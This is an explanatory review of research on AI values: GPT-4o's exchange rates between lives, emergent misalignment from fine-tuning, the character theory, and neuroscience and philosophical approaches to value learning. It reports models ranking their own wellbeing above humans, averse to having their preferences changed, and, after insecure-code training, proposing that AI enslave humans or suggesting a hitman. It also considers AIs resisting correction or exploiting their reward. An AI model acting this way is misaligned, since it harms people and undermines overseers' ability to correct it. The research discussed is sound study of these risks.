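Suppose the utility of N lives in a country is a ln N + b, where a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first. One life in the first country then has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life roughly as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

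Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strong ones, had reversed. The researchers found no sign that the models actively resist such changes. Larger models were also generally more averse to gaining power by force.

### What happens when a model can say "no preference"?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of the same eleven countries, giving it either four possible answers, each favouring one side, or five, including a neutral one. The model again favoured some countries over others when it had four answers, but it chose the neutral answer every time one was available.

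They also gave five models an opinion survey and changed only its format, for instance by listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another test, models compared job applications written to express different cultural values, and their preferences sometimes shifted a lot when they had to give reasons first.

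Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long stretches of software code before the questions. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same. Some models chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, but mostly when they had no clear preference between the two outcomes. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging the answers over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers also predicted new choices better.

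These checks show that the pattern isn't random, but they all kept the forced choice, so they don't answer the objection about neutrality. A model that treats all lives as equal might still fall back on some faint association when it has to pick a country. On the other hand, "no preference" may just be the answer that raters approve of, and a tie-breaker shouldn't outweigh several times as many lives. Khan and colleagues didn't calculate exchange rates, so the tenfold figures need a separate test with a neutral option. Until someone runs one, the figures are weak evidence of what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on it.

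Other preferences seem steadier. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. Their choices depended on the returns and risks, not on irrelevant features of the menu. ("Innate" here means only that nobody had trained the models for this task.) By contrast, Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) describes research by Rozen and colleagues in which models' values fitted the usual human structure only when the prompt gave the model a personality to play.

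A model that gives stable answers about its preferences may still not act on them. When researchers used models' favoured outcomes as incentives for better work, they found no reliable effect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that score well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively when they work as agents and their goals conflict.

### Why does a bad habit spread?

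A model's preferences can also change with further training, and some changes are much easier to produce than others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband.

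After the extra training, 20 percent of its answers to a set of selected questions were of this kind, compared with none before. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, reckless sports tips and a professed taste for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

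Marks and colleagues explain this with their theory of characters, in which each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a helpful character writes flawed code 1 percent of the time, while a generally malicious character and one that sabotages only code each do so 50 percent of the time.

| Character | Probability at first | After 1 flawed answer | After 2 | After 5 |
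|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 64% | 3% | about 0% |
| Generally malicious | 1% | 32% | 88% | 91% |
| Sabotages only code | 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 9% |

The malicious character and the specialist are equally likely to write the flawed code, so the malicious one stays ten times as likely as the specialist. It started out more likely because human writing contains many villains but few people who are kind except when they program. If the user asks for flawed code, a helpful character would write it too, so the probabilities hardly change.

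A related explanation is that the general trait is simpler for the network to represent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect with a very small change to the network, called a rank-1 adapter. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a grid of numbers. A rank-1 adapter leaves the grid alone and adds

u × (v · x)

to the result. It measures how well the input x matches one pattern, v, and pushes the output in one fixed direction, u, by a corresponding amount. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the adapter needs only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. This was enough to make a model broadly misaligned, which suggests that pre-training had already given it something like a general direction for bad behaviour.

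To give bad advice only about medicine, a network needs both the push and a condition that keeps it switched off elsewhere. If every training example is about medicine, adding the condition doesn't reduce the training loss, so training doesn't favor learning it. The adapter result alone doesn't prove that this is why the misalignment is broad, because v could in principle serve as the condition. But Soligo and colleagues compared broad and narrow misalignment and argue that the broad kind is easier to induce. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find a convincing one, though other methods might.

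### The case against an evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that harmful training makes a model switch to an evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal response to each of 822 prompts was from its average response to the training examples. They then trained the model and rated how evil its answers were. The further a prompt was from the training examples, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data. When they told a model to act evil instead of training it, distance made no such difference.

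The form of the examples also mattered, since rewriting advice or chat as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misaligned answers by about half on average. The researchers also looked for the internal direction associated with misalignment. In one model, bad medical advice and risky financial advice gave similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. Bad medical advice and insecure code gave unrelated directions, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

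*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds another reason for caution. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick correction disappeared.

These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over completely, or that all harmful training shares one bad direction. They fit better with a looser version of the theory, in which several unpleasant characters become more likely, particularly in situations like those in training. Betley and colleagues had already found stronger effects when questions resembled the training examples. Narrow training easily produces broad misalignment, but the narrow behaviour remained stronger in their tests, where GPT-4o wrote insecure code four times as often as it gave misaligned answers elsewhere.

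Language models therefore have something like the prepared learning of Garcia's rats, which needed very little experience to connect a taste with illness. Pre-training apparently prepares the models as evolution prepared the rats. Betley and colleagues found the effect even in a model that had been through pre-training only, so post-training isn't necessary for it. Dispositions that aren't bad can also be easy to train. In the study of investment choices, researchers could set a model's tolerance for risk quite precisely. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

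### How alike are different models?

If pre-training determines which characters a model can easily take on, models that learn from similar text should end up with similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities did become more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect this is because their training data overlaps.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement among five American and five Chinese models. They took 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and offered four possible actions at a time, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values, such as security or tradition. They then calculated how often each model chose each value. The correlation between these ten figures was at least 0.99 for any two models, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

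The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Each model answered thousands of questions, but each person answered only about 107. With so few answers, chance alone would typically move a person's share for each value by about 3 percentage points. The average of the 47 people also correlated at 0.99 with the average of the models. One possible reason is that some values suit these dilemmas better. If the kind action is usually the sensible one, almost any competent adviser will often choose it. GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Qwen, also wrote all the possible actions.

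Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they picked, which made the choice matter slightly more. Nearly all the models liked explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. They were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks if the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

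| What the models did | Correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Chose actions in Reddit dilemmas (Huang and colleagues) | 0.99–1.00 |
| Chose types of question to answer (Wang and colleagues) | about 0.79 |
| Chose types of professional work (Wang and colleagues) | about 0.5–0.6 |

Models agreed less about work than about questions, and they differed more visibly when they had free time and some tools. Two drew mathematical patterns, while another read astronomy news. Yet when the same 20 models could write about anything, 84 percent of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. Every model in the investment study was risk averse, but the degree varied with the company that made it.

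Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", because companies reward models for doing tedious work and have no obvious reason to make them dislike it. But people often write that such work is boring, and a model could have learned the dislike from their writing. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to test the same models before post-training, which Wang and colleagues couldn't do.

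### Would different text produce different preferences?

Comparing American and Chinese models is a poor test of whether models acquire the same preferences independently, because their makers can draw on much of the same internet. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models tend to reproduce the dominant Western norms in their training text. Agreement between such models may therefore come mostly from learning in similar surroundings, one of the three ways a preference can become widespread without being built in.

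Models trained only on old text offer a better comparison. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) evaluates several whose training text ends at dates between 1875 and 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", a small model continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given a neutral opening, a larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice. The small model had clearly learned a prejudice from the old text, but one continuation of a loaded phrase isn't enough to measure a lasting preference.

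*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) comes closer to measuring one. It uses a model trained on 260 billion words and word fragments of English from before 1930. The model judges situations as good, bad or neither and gives a reason. Because its verdicts sometimes varied, the researchers sampled its answers repeatedly, and they asked people to predict them.

A fuller test would give the same forced choices to models of equal size trained on text from different centuries. Size matters because less capable models choose less consistently, and the models trained on old text are small by current standards. The models should also have had no post-training on modern conversations, which could reintroduce modern values. Preferences that differed between these models would probably come from the period of their training text. Any they shared could still have been learned from people, since writers in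 1875 also disliked pain and wanted company.

Preferences that would arise with any data at all will be harder to identify. An aversion to having one's preferences changed is a plausible candidate, because keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. But a model could also pick up this aversion from stories about AI, which are full of machines that resist their makers, without working out that it was useful. A Claude model seems to have picked up another idea from writing about AI. When Marks and colleagues started its answer with words about a secret goal it should not reveal, it continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

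## How much of human value would an AI have to learn?

Language models learn about human wants from text, but a child also starts with innate rewards. We can roughly estimate how much an AI would have to learn by comparing the size of that innate set with the range of things an adult wants.

### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which means the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the brain's wiring. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a mismatch Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

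Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could store the full list more than 2,000 times over. The human genome is too small for such a list, so it has to provide rules for wiring a brain instead.

Human wants may take much less space than the wiring. Steven Byrnes's guess was thousands of lines of code for the innate rewards and millions or billions for an adult's wants. If a line takes 40 bytes, the sizes compare as follows:

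| What one would have to describe | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Innate rewards (5,000 lines) | 0.2 megabytes |
| An adult's wants (1 million lines) | 40 megabytes |
| The human genome | 750 megabytes |
| An adult's wants (1 billion lines) | 40,000 megabytes |
| Every connection in the brain | 460 million megabytes |

Nobody has measured the number of lines, and the genome also encodes the rest of the body. But the lower estimate for an adult's wants would fit in the genome, so size alone doesn't prove that people learn most of what they want. The content of those wants is better evidence, since genes can't contain the names of someone's friends or the rules of their religion.

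### How a short program can produce a complicated result

A short program can produce something complicated just by running for a long time. The rules of Go are simple, but Zador points out that an instruction to find the best network for playing it can produce a very sophisticated player. A program can also reuse a part. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) notes that evolution can duplicate a working module and adapt the copy to a new purpose.

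A program can also get information from its surroundings. Asterisk describes a model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how babies might learn where other people are looking. The model starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The mover is usually a hand, so the baby learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so a baby that can also find faces can then learn how eyes look when they point in a given direction. Genes don't need to supply a picture of a hand, because babies grow up around hands.

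A person's surroundings can supply a great deal of information. A person is awake for roughly 380 million seconds between birth and the age of 18. Keeping just 16 bits from each second, about two letters of plain text, would add up to as much information as the whole genome holds. The senses deliver far more than that, though it's unclear how much the brain keeps.

The drawback is that what an AI comes to want depends on its surroundings as well as its program. An AI with an exact copy of a child's innate rewards could still come to want very different things if it were trained in a data centre. To reproduce human values this way, engineers would also need to know which parts of a human life shape those values.

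### Simulating the genomic bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability can pass through a small genome. They used one neural network as the brain and a much smaller one as the genome. Each neuron in the "brain" had a label made of ones and zeros. The "genome" network g took the labels of two neurons, bᵢ and bⱼ, and calculated the strength of the connection between them:

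wᵢⱼ = g(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Doubling the number of neurons makes each label only one digit longer, so a small genome can describe a very large brain.

The researchers trained the brain on a task for a while, adjusted the genome to reproduce the brain's connections as closely as possible, and used the genome to build a new brain. They repeated this cycle, 500 times for the simplest task, and then tested newly built brains before any training.

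| Task | Times smaller the genome was | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| The same, with a smaller genome | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time in either task. In a video game, newborn networks played almost as well as trained ones, even when their genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the brain.

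One of the ten photograph categories was cats, so a small genome can hold most of what a network needs to recognise a cat without ever having seen one. This weakens any argument that genes lack the room to specify such concepts. But Alex Turner argued that genes can't encode in advance where a learned concept will form, and the simulation avoids that difficulty because the genome sets every connection and the categories never change. Each simulated genome also copied what the previous brain had learned, which real genes can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but think the net effect is similar to that of natural selection. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value.

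Innate ability gave the networks a head start but didn't make them learn faster. A genome that had evolved for digits even slowed learning slightly on pictures of clothes.

Results with a simulated cheetah were more encouraging. The cheetahs were rewarded for moving forward quickly, and those that started with random connections often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs. Those whose starting connections came from a genome about a fifth of the brain's size ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that a small genome filters out odd tricks because they are harder to compress. If that holds more generally, the genome's small size may have helped make innate behaviour robust.

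### Rebuilding the innate rewards

Byrnes wants researchers to work out the circuits behind human social instincts and build them into AI. In *Two paths forward*, he proposes that the right instincts and the right life experience together would produce an AI with prosocial goals. His best argument is that many people with these instincts grow up to be both kind and clever, whereas nature offers no example of a powerful mind whose goals someone else chose directly.

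A good upbringing would not be enough to give an AI human values. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection and sometimes been badly injured by them. Children respond to loving parents partly because they have innate machinery for doing so, and an AI that wanted only paperclips would still want only paperclips however kindly it was raised.

Engineers could try to leave out the worse human instincts. Byrnes thinks the circuits for compassion and for enjoying other people's misfortune can be separated. If f, the friend-or-enemy factor in the sympathy formula, could never fall below zero, the AI would feel compassion but no spite. Byrnes expects changes like this to have side effects. For example, an AI that didn't mind a bully's success might be less motivated to stop the bully.

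The main objection is that the human example applies fully only to an AI that resembles people in every relevant way. Byrnes accepts that such an AI is unlikely. A real one probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person has real ones. Researchers may also understand only a fifth of the relevant circuitry, the part that explains most social behaviour. To predict what the resulting AI would want, they would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and nobody has one.

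The AI might also learn the rewards too well. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that a learner can come to match its reward function so closely that it exploits the function's mistakes, for instance by forcing people to give it positive feedback. An AI that finds it rewarding when people look pleased could try to control their facial expressions.

Experience adds more uncertainty about what an AI would value. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a child might come to take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses. The older children they admire might value that knowledge, or they might just love the films. An AI with a human-like capacity for pride could similarly get its idea of virtue from whoever it happened to admire. It would also keep learning after its makers released it, much as adults who move away from home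 often drop their parents' habits. Byrnes still thinks an AI's "childhood" matters, because the AI might do something irreversible, or rewrite its own code, while it still had its early desires.

Companies may not choose this approach even if it works. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes predicts that someone who wants an AI to make money will reward it for increasing a bank balance, which is much easier to program than compassion. Asterisk points out that a plan designed for brain-like AI may also have little direct use if language models remain the leading kind of AI.

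### Learning values from words

Beren Millidge, another researcher who connects neuroscience with AI safety, thinks human values are mostly verbal concepts. Hunger and pain strongly motivate people, but someone who is fed, warm and safe gets few strong primary rewards. Millidge thinks such a person often decides what to do based on ideas of what one *should* do, which come mainly from language and culture.

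This would help explain why people can change their values after reading a book or joining a new group, and why many people hold contradictory values. It would also mean that a language model, which learns from much of the same language as people do, should form similar concepts of honesty or fairness without needing a copy of the human brainstem. It might even live up to these ideals better than people do, because it would lack the drives that tempt people to violate them. Millidge considers the details speculative and expects some to be wrong.

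The main problem is that an AI can know what people value without being moved by it. A language model can track what the characters in a story want without wanting it too. Byrnes gives the example of intelligent people with sociopathy, who can correctly say what is honourable or just but aren't motivated by it. He also imagines telling someone that they ought to put pebbles in their ears. If they keep asking why, the explanation has to end with something they already care about, or it won't persuade them.

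Millidge recognises this gap. He says developers need to give an AI good concepts of human values, train it to pursue them, and make sure that neither clever outsiders nor the AI's own planning can subvert them. He expects the first task to become easier as models improve, and considers the second the most uncertain.

Training on ratings gives a language model something to pursue, but it may not be the concept the developers had in mind. Suppose every highly rated answer is honest and also *sounds* honest. The rule from the spider example, in which all active concepts share credit for a correct prediction, would give each concept a weight of 0.5. The model would then predict the same reward for an honest answer that sounds evasive as for a lie that sounds honest. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't change the weights, because the two concepts always appear together, so the model could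 distinguish them perfectly and still give them equal weight.

This also makes preferences harder to correct than beliefs. An engineer with a false belief about steel may discover the error when a bridge collapses. An AI that wants only to sound honest can predict everything correctly, including people's disappointment, and still have no reason to change what it wants.

### Why choices don't reveal values

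An AI could also try to infer what people want from what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The inference is difficult because people make mistakes. Their choices depend on both their goals and their biases, and an observer sees only the choices.

Suppose Mia can have cake or fruit. The cake gives her 2 units of pleasure, and the fruit gives her 1 unit of pleasure and some benefit to her health. Two very different descriptions of Mia fit her behaviour:

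| | How much she values the health benefit | How much of it she takes into account | Pull of the fruit | Pull of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia cares little about health | 0.75 | All | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 2 |
| Mia cares a lot but is careless | 3 | A quarter | 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 | 2 |

Both descriptions predict that she will choose the cake. If she is offered a smaller slice worth 1.5, both predict that she will take the fruit. In every choice of this kind, her behaviour depends only on the value multiplied by the share she takes into account, and that product is 0.75 in both descriptions. But a helpful AI should give the first Mia cake and remind the second about her health.

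A third description also fits, in which Mia hates cake and always chooses what she likes least. In 2018, the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is general, because any behaviour is compatible with any goal under a suitable account of how someone makes decisions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, isn't enough here. The simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that a person intends everything they do, including their mistakes. A sensible account with ordinary goals and human biases is more complicated. Asking Mia what she wants doesn't get around the proof, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and she could be biased in how she describes herself.

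An observer therefore has to assume something about people before watching them, and knowledge of innate drives can supply some of those assumptions. Newborns drink more sugar water than plain water, so it is very unlikely that Mia secretly hates sweetness. Someone who knew how sodium deficiency changes the value of salt could have predicted what the salt-starved rats would do, even though their past choices didn't reveal it.

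Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay have suggested that an AI could start from the drives humans share with other mammals. It would assume that people probably feel hunger and loneliness, without needing to feel them itself, and learn the rest from their behaviour. The best argument for this approach is that researchers can investigate these drives directly, for example by stimulating the circuits that make a mouse seek company, instead of guessing its motives from what it does.

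However, these drives leave out much of what people disagree about. Knowing that Mia likes sweetness doesn't show which of the first two descriptions is right, because that depends on how much she values her long-term health. No mouse experiment can settle whether she would want her savings to go to her children or to strangers. Mammals also fight for dominance, so an AI that treated every shared drive as something to satisfy would help people do things they later regret. The assumptions help rule out bizarre explanations of human behaviour, but they are much less useful for choosing between plausible ones.

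### How close is close enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect all such approximations to miss something essential. Their argument starts with how evolution produced human wants. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains that an animal could in principle have one goal, to leave descendants, and reason out everything else. Evolution couldn't redesign brains around a single goal, so it added separate drives, such as curiosity, that had helped earlier generations reproduce. People therefore want many things for their own sake, and no short principle reliably generates the whole list.

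Yudkowsky adds, in a comment on *Inner alignment in salt-starved rats*, that people underestimate how complicated this machinery is because they share it. A rat that suddenly wants salt when it needs salt looks sensible to us, but natural selection favoured only reproduction and produced elaborate machinery that contains no reference to reproduction.

Failing to learn one human value could matter a great deal. Suppose a good life needs both company and freedom, and an AI has 10 units of effort to divide between them. It has learned that people value company but not that they value freedom.

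| Company | Freedom | Value if the two multiply | Value if the two add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A weak AI that shifts one unit towards company does little harm. A powerful one that carries out its plan completely makes life worthless if the values are multiplied together, but does no harm if they are added. The danger of an approximation therefore depends on how strongly the AI pursues its goals and on whether more of one good thing can make up for losing another. For at least some human values it probably can't, since few people would accept permanent imprisonment in exchange for any amount of company.

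The best objection is that no two people have exactly the same values, not even parents and their children, yet most people would not consider a world shaped by a decent stranger's values worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people share nearly all the same innate machinery and so differ mainly in how they balance the same goods, while an AI might not value some of those goods at all. This reply is strong if an AI learns its values once and then acts on them without limit, but weaker if people can notice that freedom is disappearing and correct the AI. However, an AI that wants only company would have a reason to resist correction.

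### Which values should an AI learn?

So far, "human values" has covered inherited drives, present priorities and the values people would hold on reflection, which can conflict. Someone who feels a neighbour's pain more strongly than a stranger's may have inherited drives that favour the neighbour. They might now give all their spare money to local people, but decide on reflection that strangers matter just as much. Rebuilding innate rewards in an AI would reproduce the inherited drives, or an edited version of them. Watching people's choices would mostly reveal their present priorities. Text contains people's ideals as well as their habits, but it doesn't show which ideals they would keep after thinking carefully.

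Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the possible targets into four kinds:

- what people prefer, either now or if they were better informed
- the result of a procedure, such as a referendum
- a particular moral goal, such as acting with compassion
- whatever meets a moral standard that nobody has yet spelled out, such as the true moral theory

Human preferences are easier to measure than moral goals, but some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record is poor enough that an AI that copied our preferences could cause a catastrophe. Moral goals avoid that problem, but researchers don't agree on which to choose or how to measure them.

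Evolution makes the choice harder. Dale and Saad adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we likewise lack a good reason to hold our moral beliefs, because natural selection shaped them and it favours beliefs that help people reproduce, whether or not they are true.

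The argument undermines some beliefs more than others. An ancestor with false beliefs about where lions were would often have died, so natural selection favored accurate ones. A belief that one's own group matters more than others could have helped people reproduce whether or not it was true. The argument doesn't apply to a liking for sweetness, because that is not a belief about what is morally right.

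Some philosophers use the argument against particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it undermines selfishness but leaves impartial concern for everyone intact. Others, such as Joyce and Sharon Street, apply it to morality as a whole. If the broadest version were right, nobody could choose a target by asking which values are correct. Appealing to "the true moral theory" wouldn't help, because the decision to follow it would rest on a debunked value. Critics reply that such arguments prove too much, because they would also undermine many other beliefs.

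One response is that moral truths depend on human attitudes, as rules of etiquette do. Learning where our table manners came from doesn't show that they are mistaken. But this view only partly protects our present values. If what is right is whatever people would accept after informed reflection, learning where a value came from could change their minds about it. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief after learning why humans tend to hold it.

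The arguments matter for AI even if they are bad, because an AI might accept them. Developers could give an AI values they approve of, and it could abandon those values after release when it reads a debunking argument. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide the arguments, since the premises are scattered across biology and philosophy and a capable AI could put them together. It might even notice that someone had removed the arguments and conclude that they must be good. It could also apply the same reasoning to its own values, because they come from training by people who had their own motives.

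Teaching the AI to respond correctly isn't straightforward either. It could imitate experts, but experts on these arguments disagree. It could infer human goals from behaviour, but even if it inferred the right ones, it could still lose them when it encountered such an argument.

Dale and Saad therefore think an AI should err towards changing its values too little, as long as people can still correct it. People can make a missed correction later, but a powerful AI that wrongly abandons its concern for them might never let them correct it. They suggest dividing decisions among several AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. An argument that persuaded one would then be less likely to persuade enough of the others for the group to act. Dale and Saad admit that such a group would often do nothing, which would work badly for driving on a motorway.
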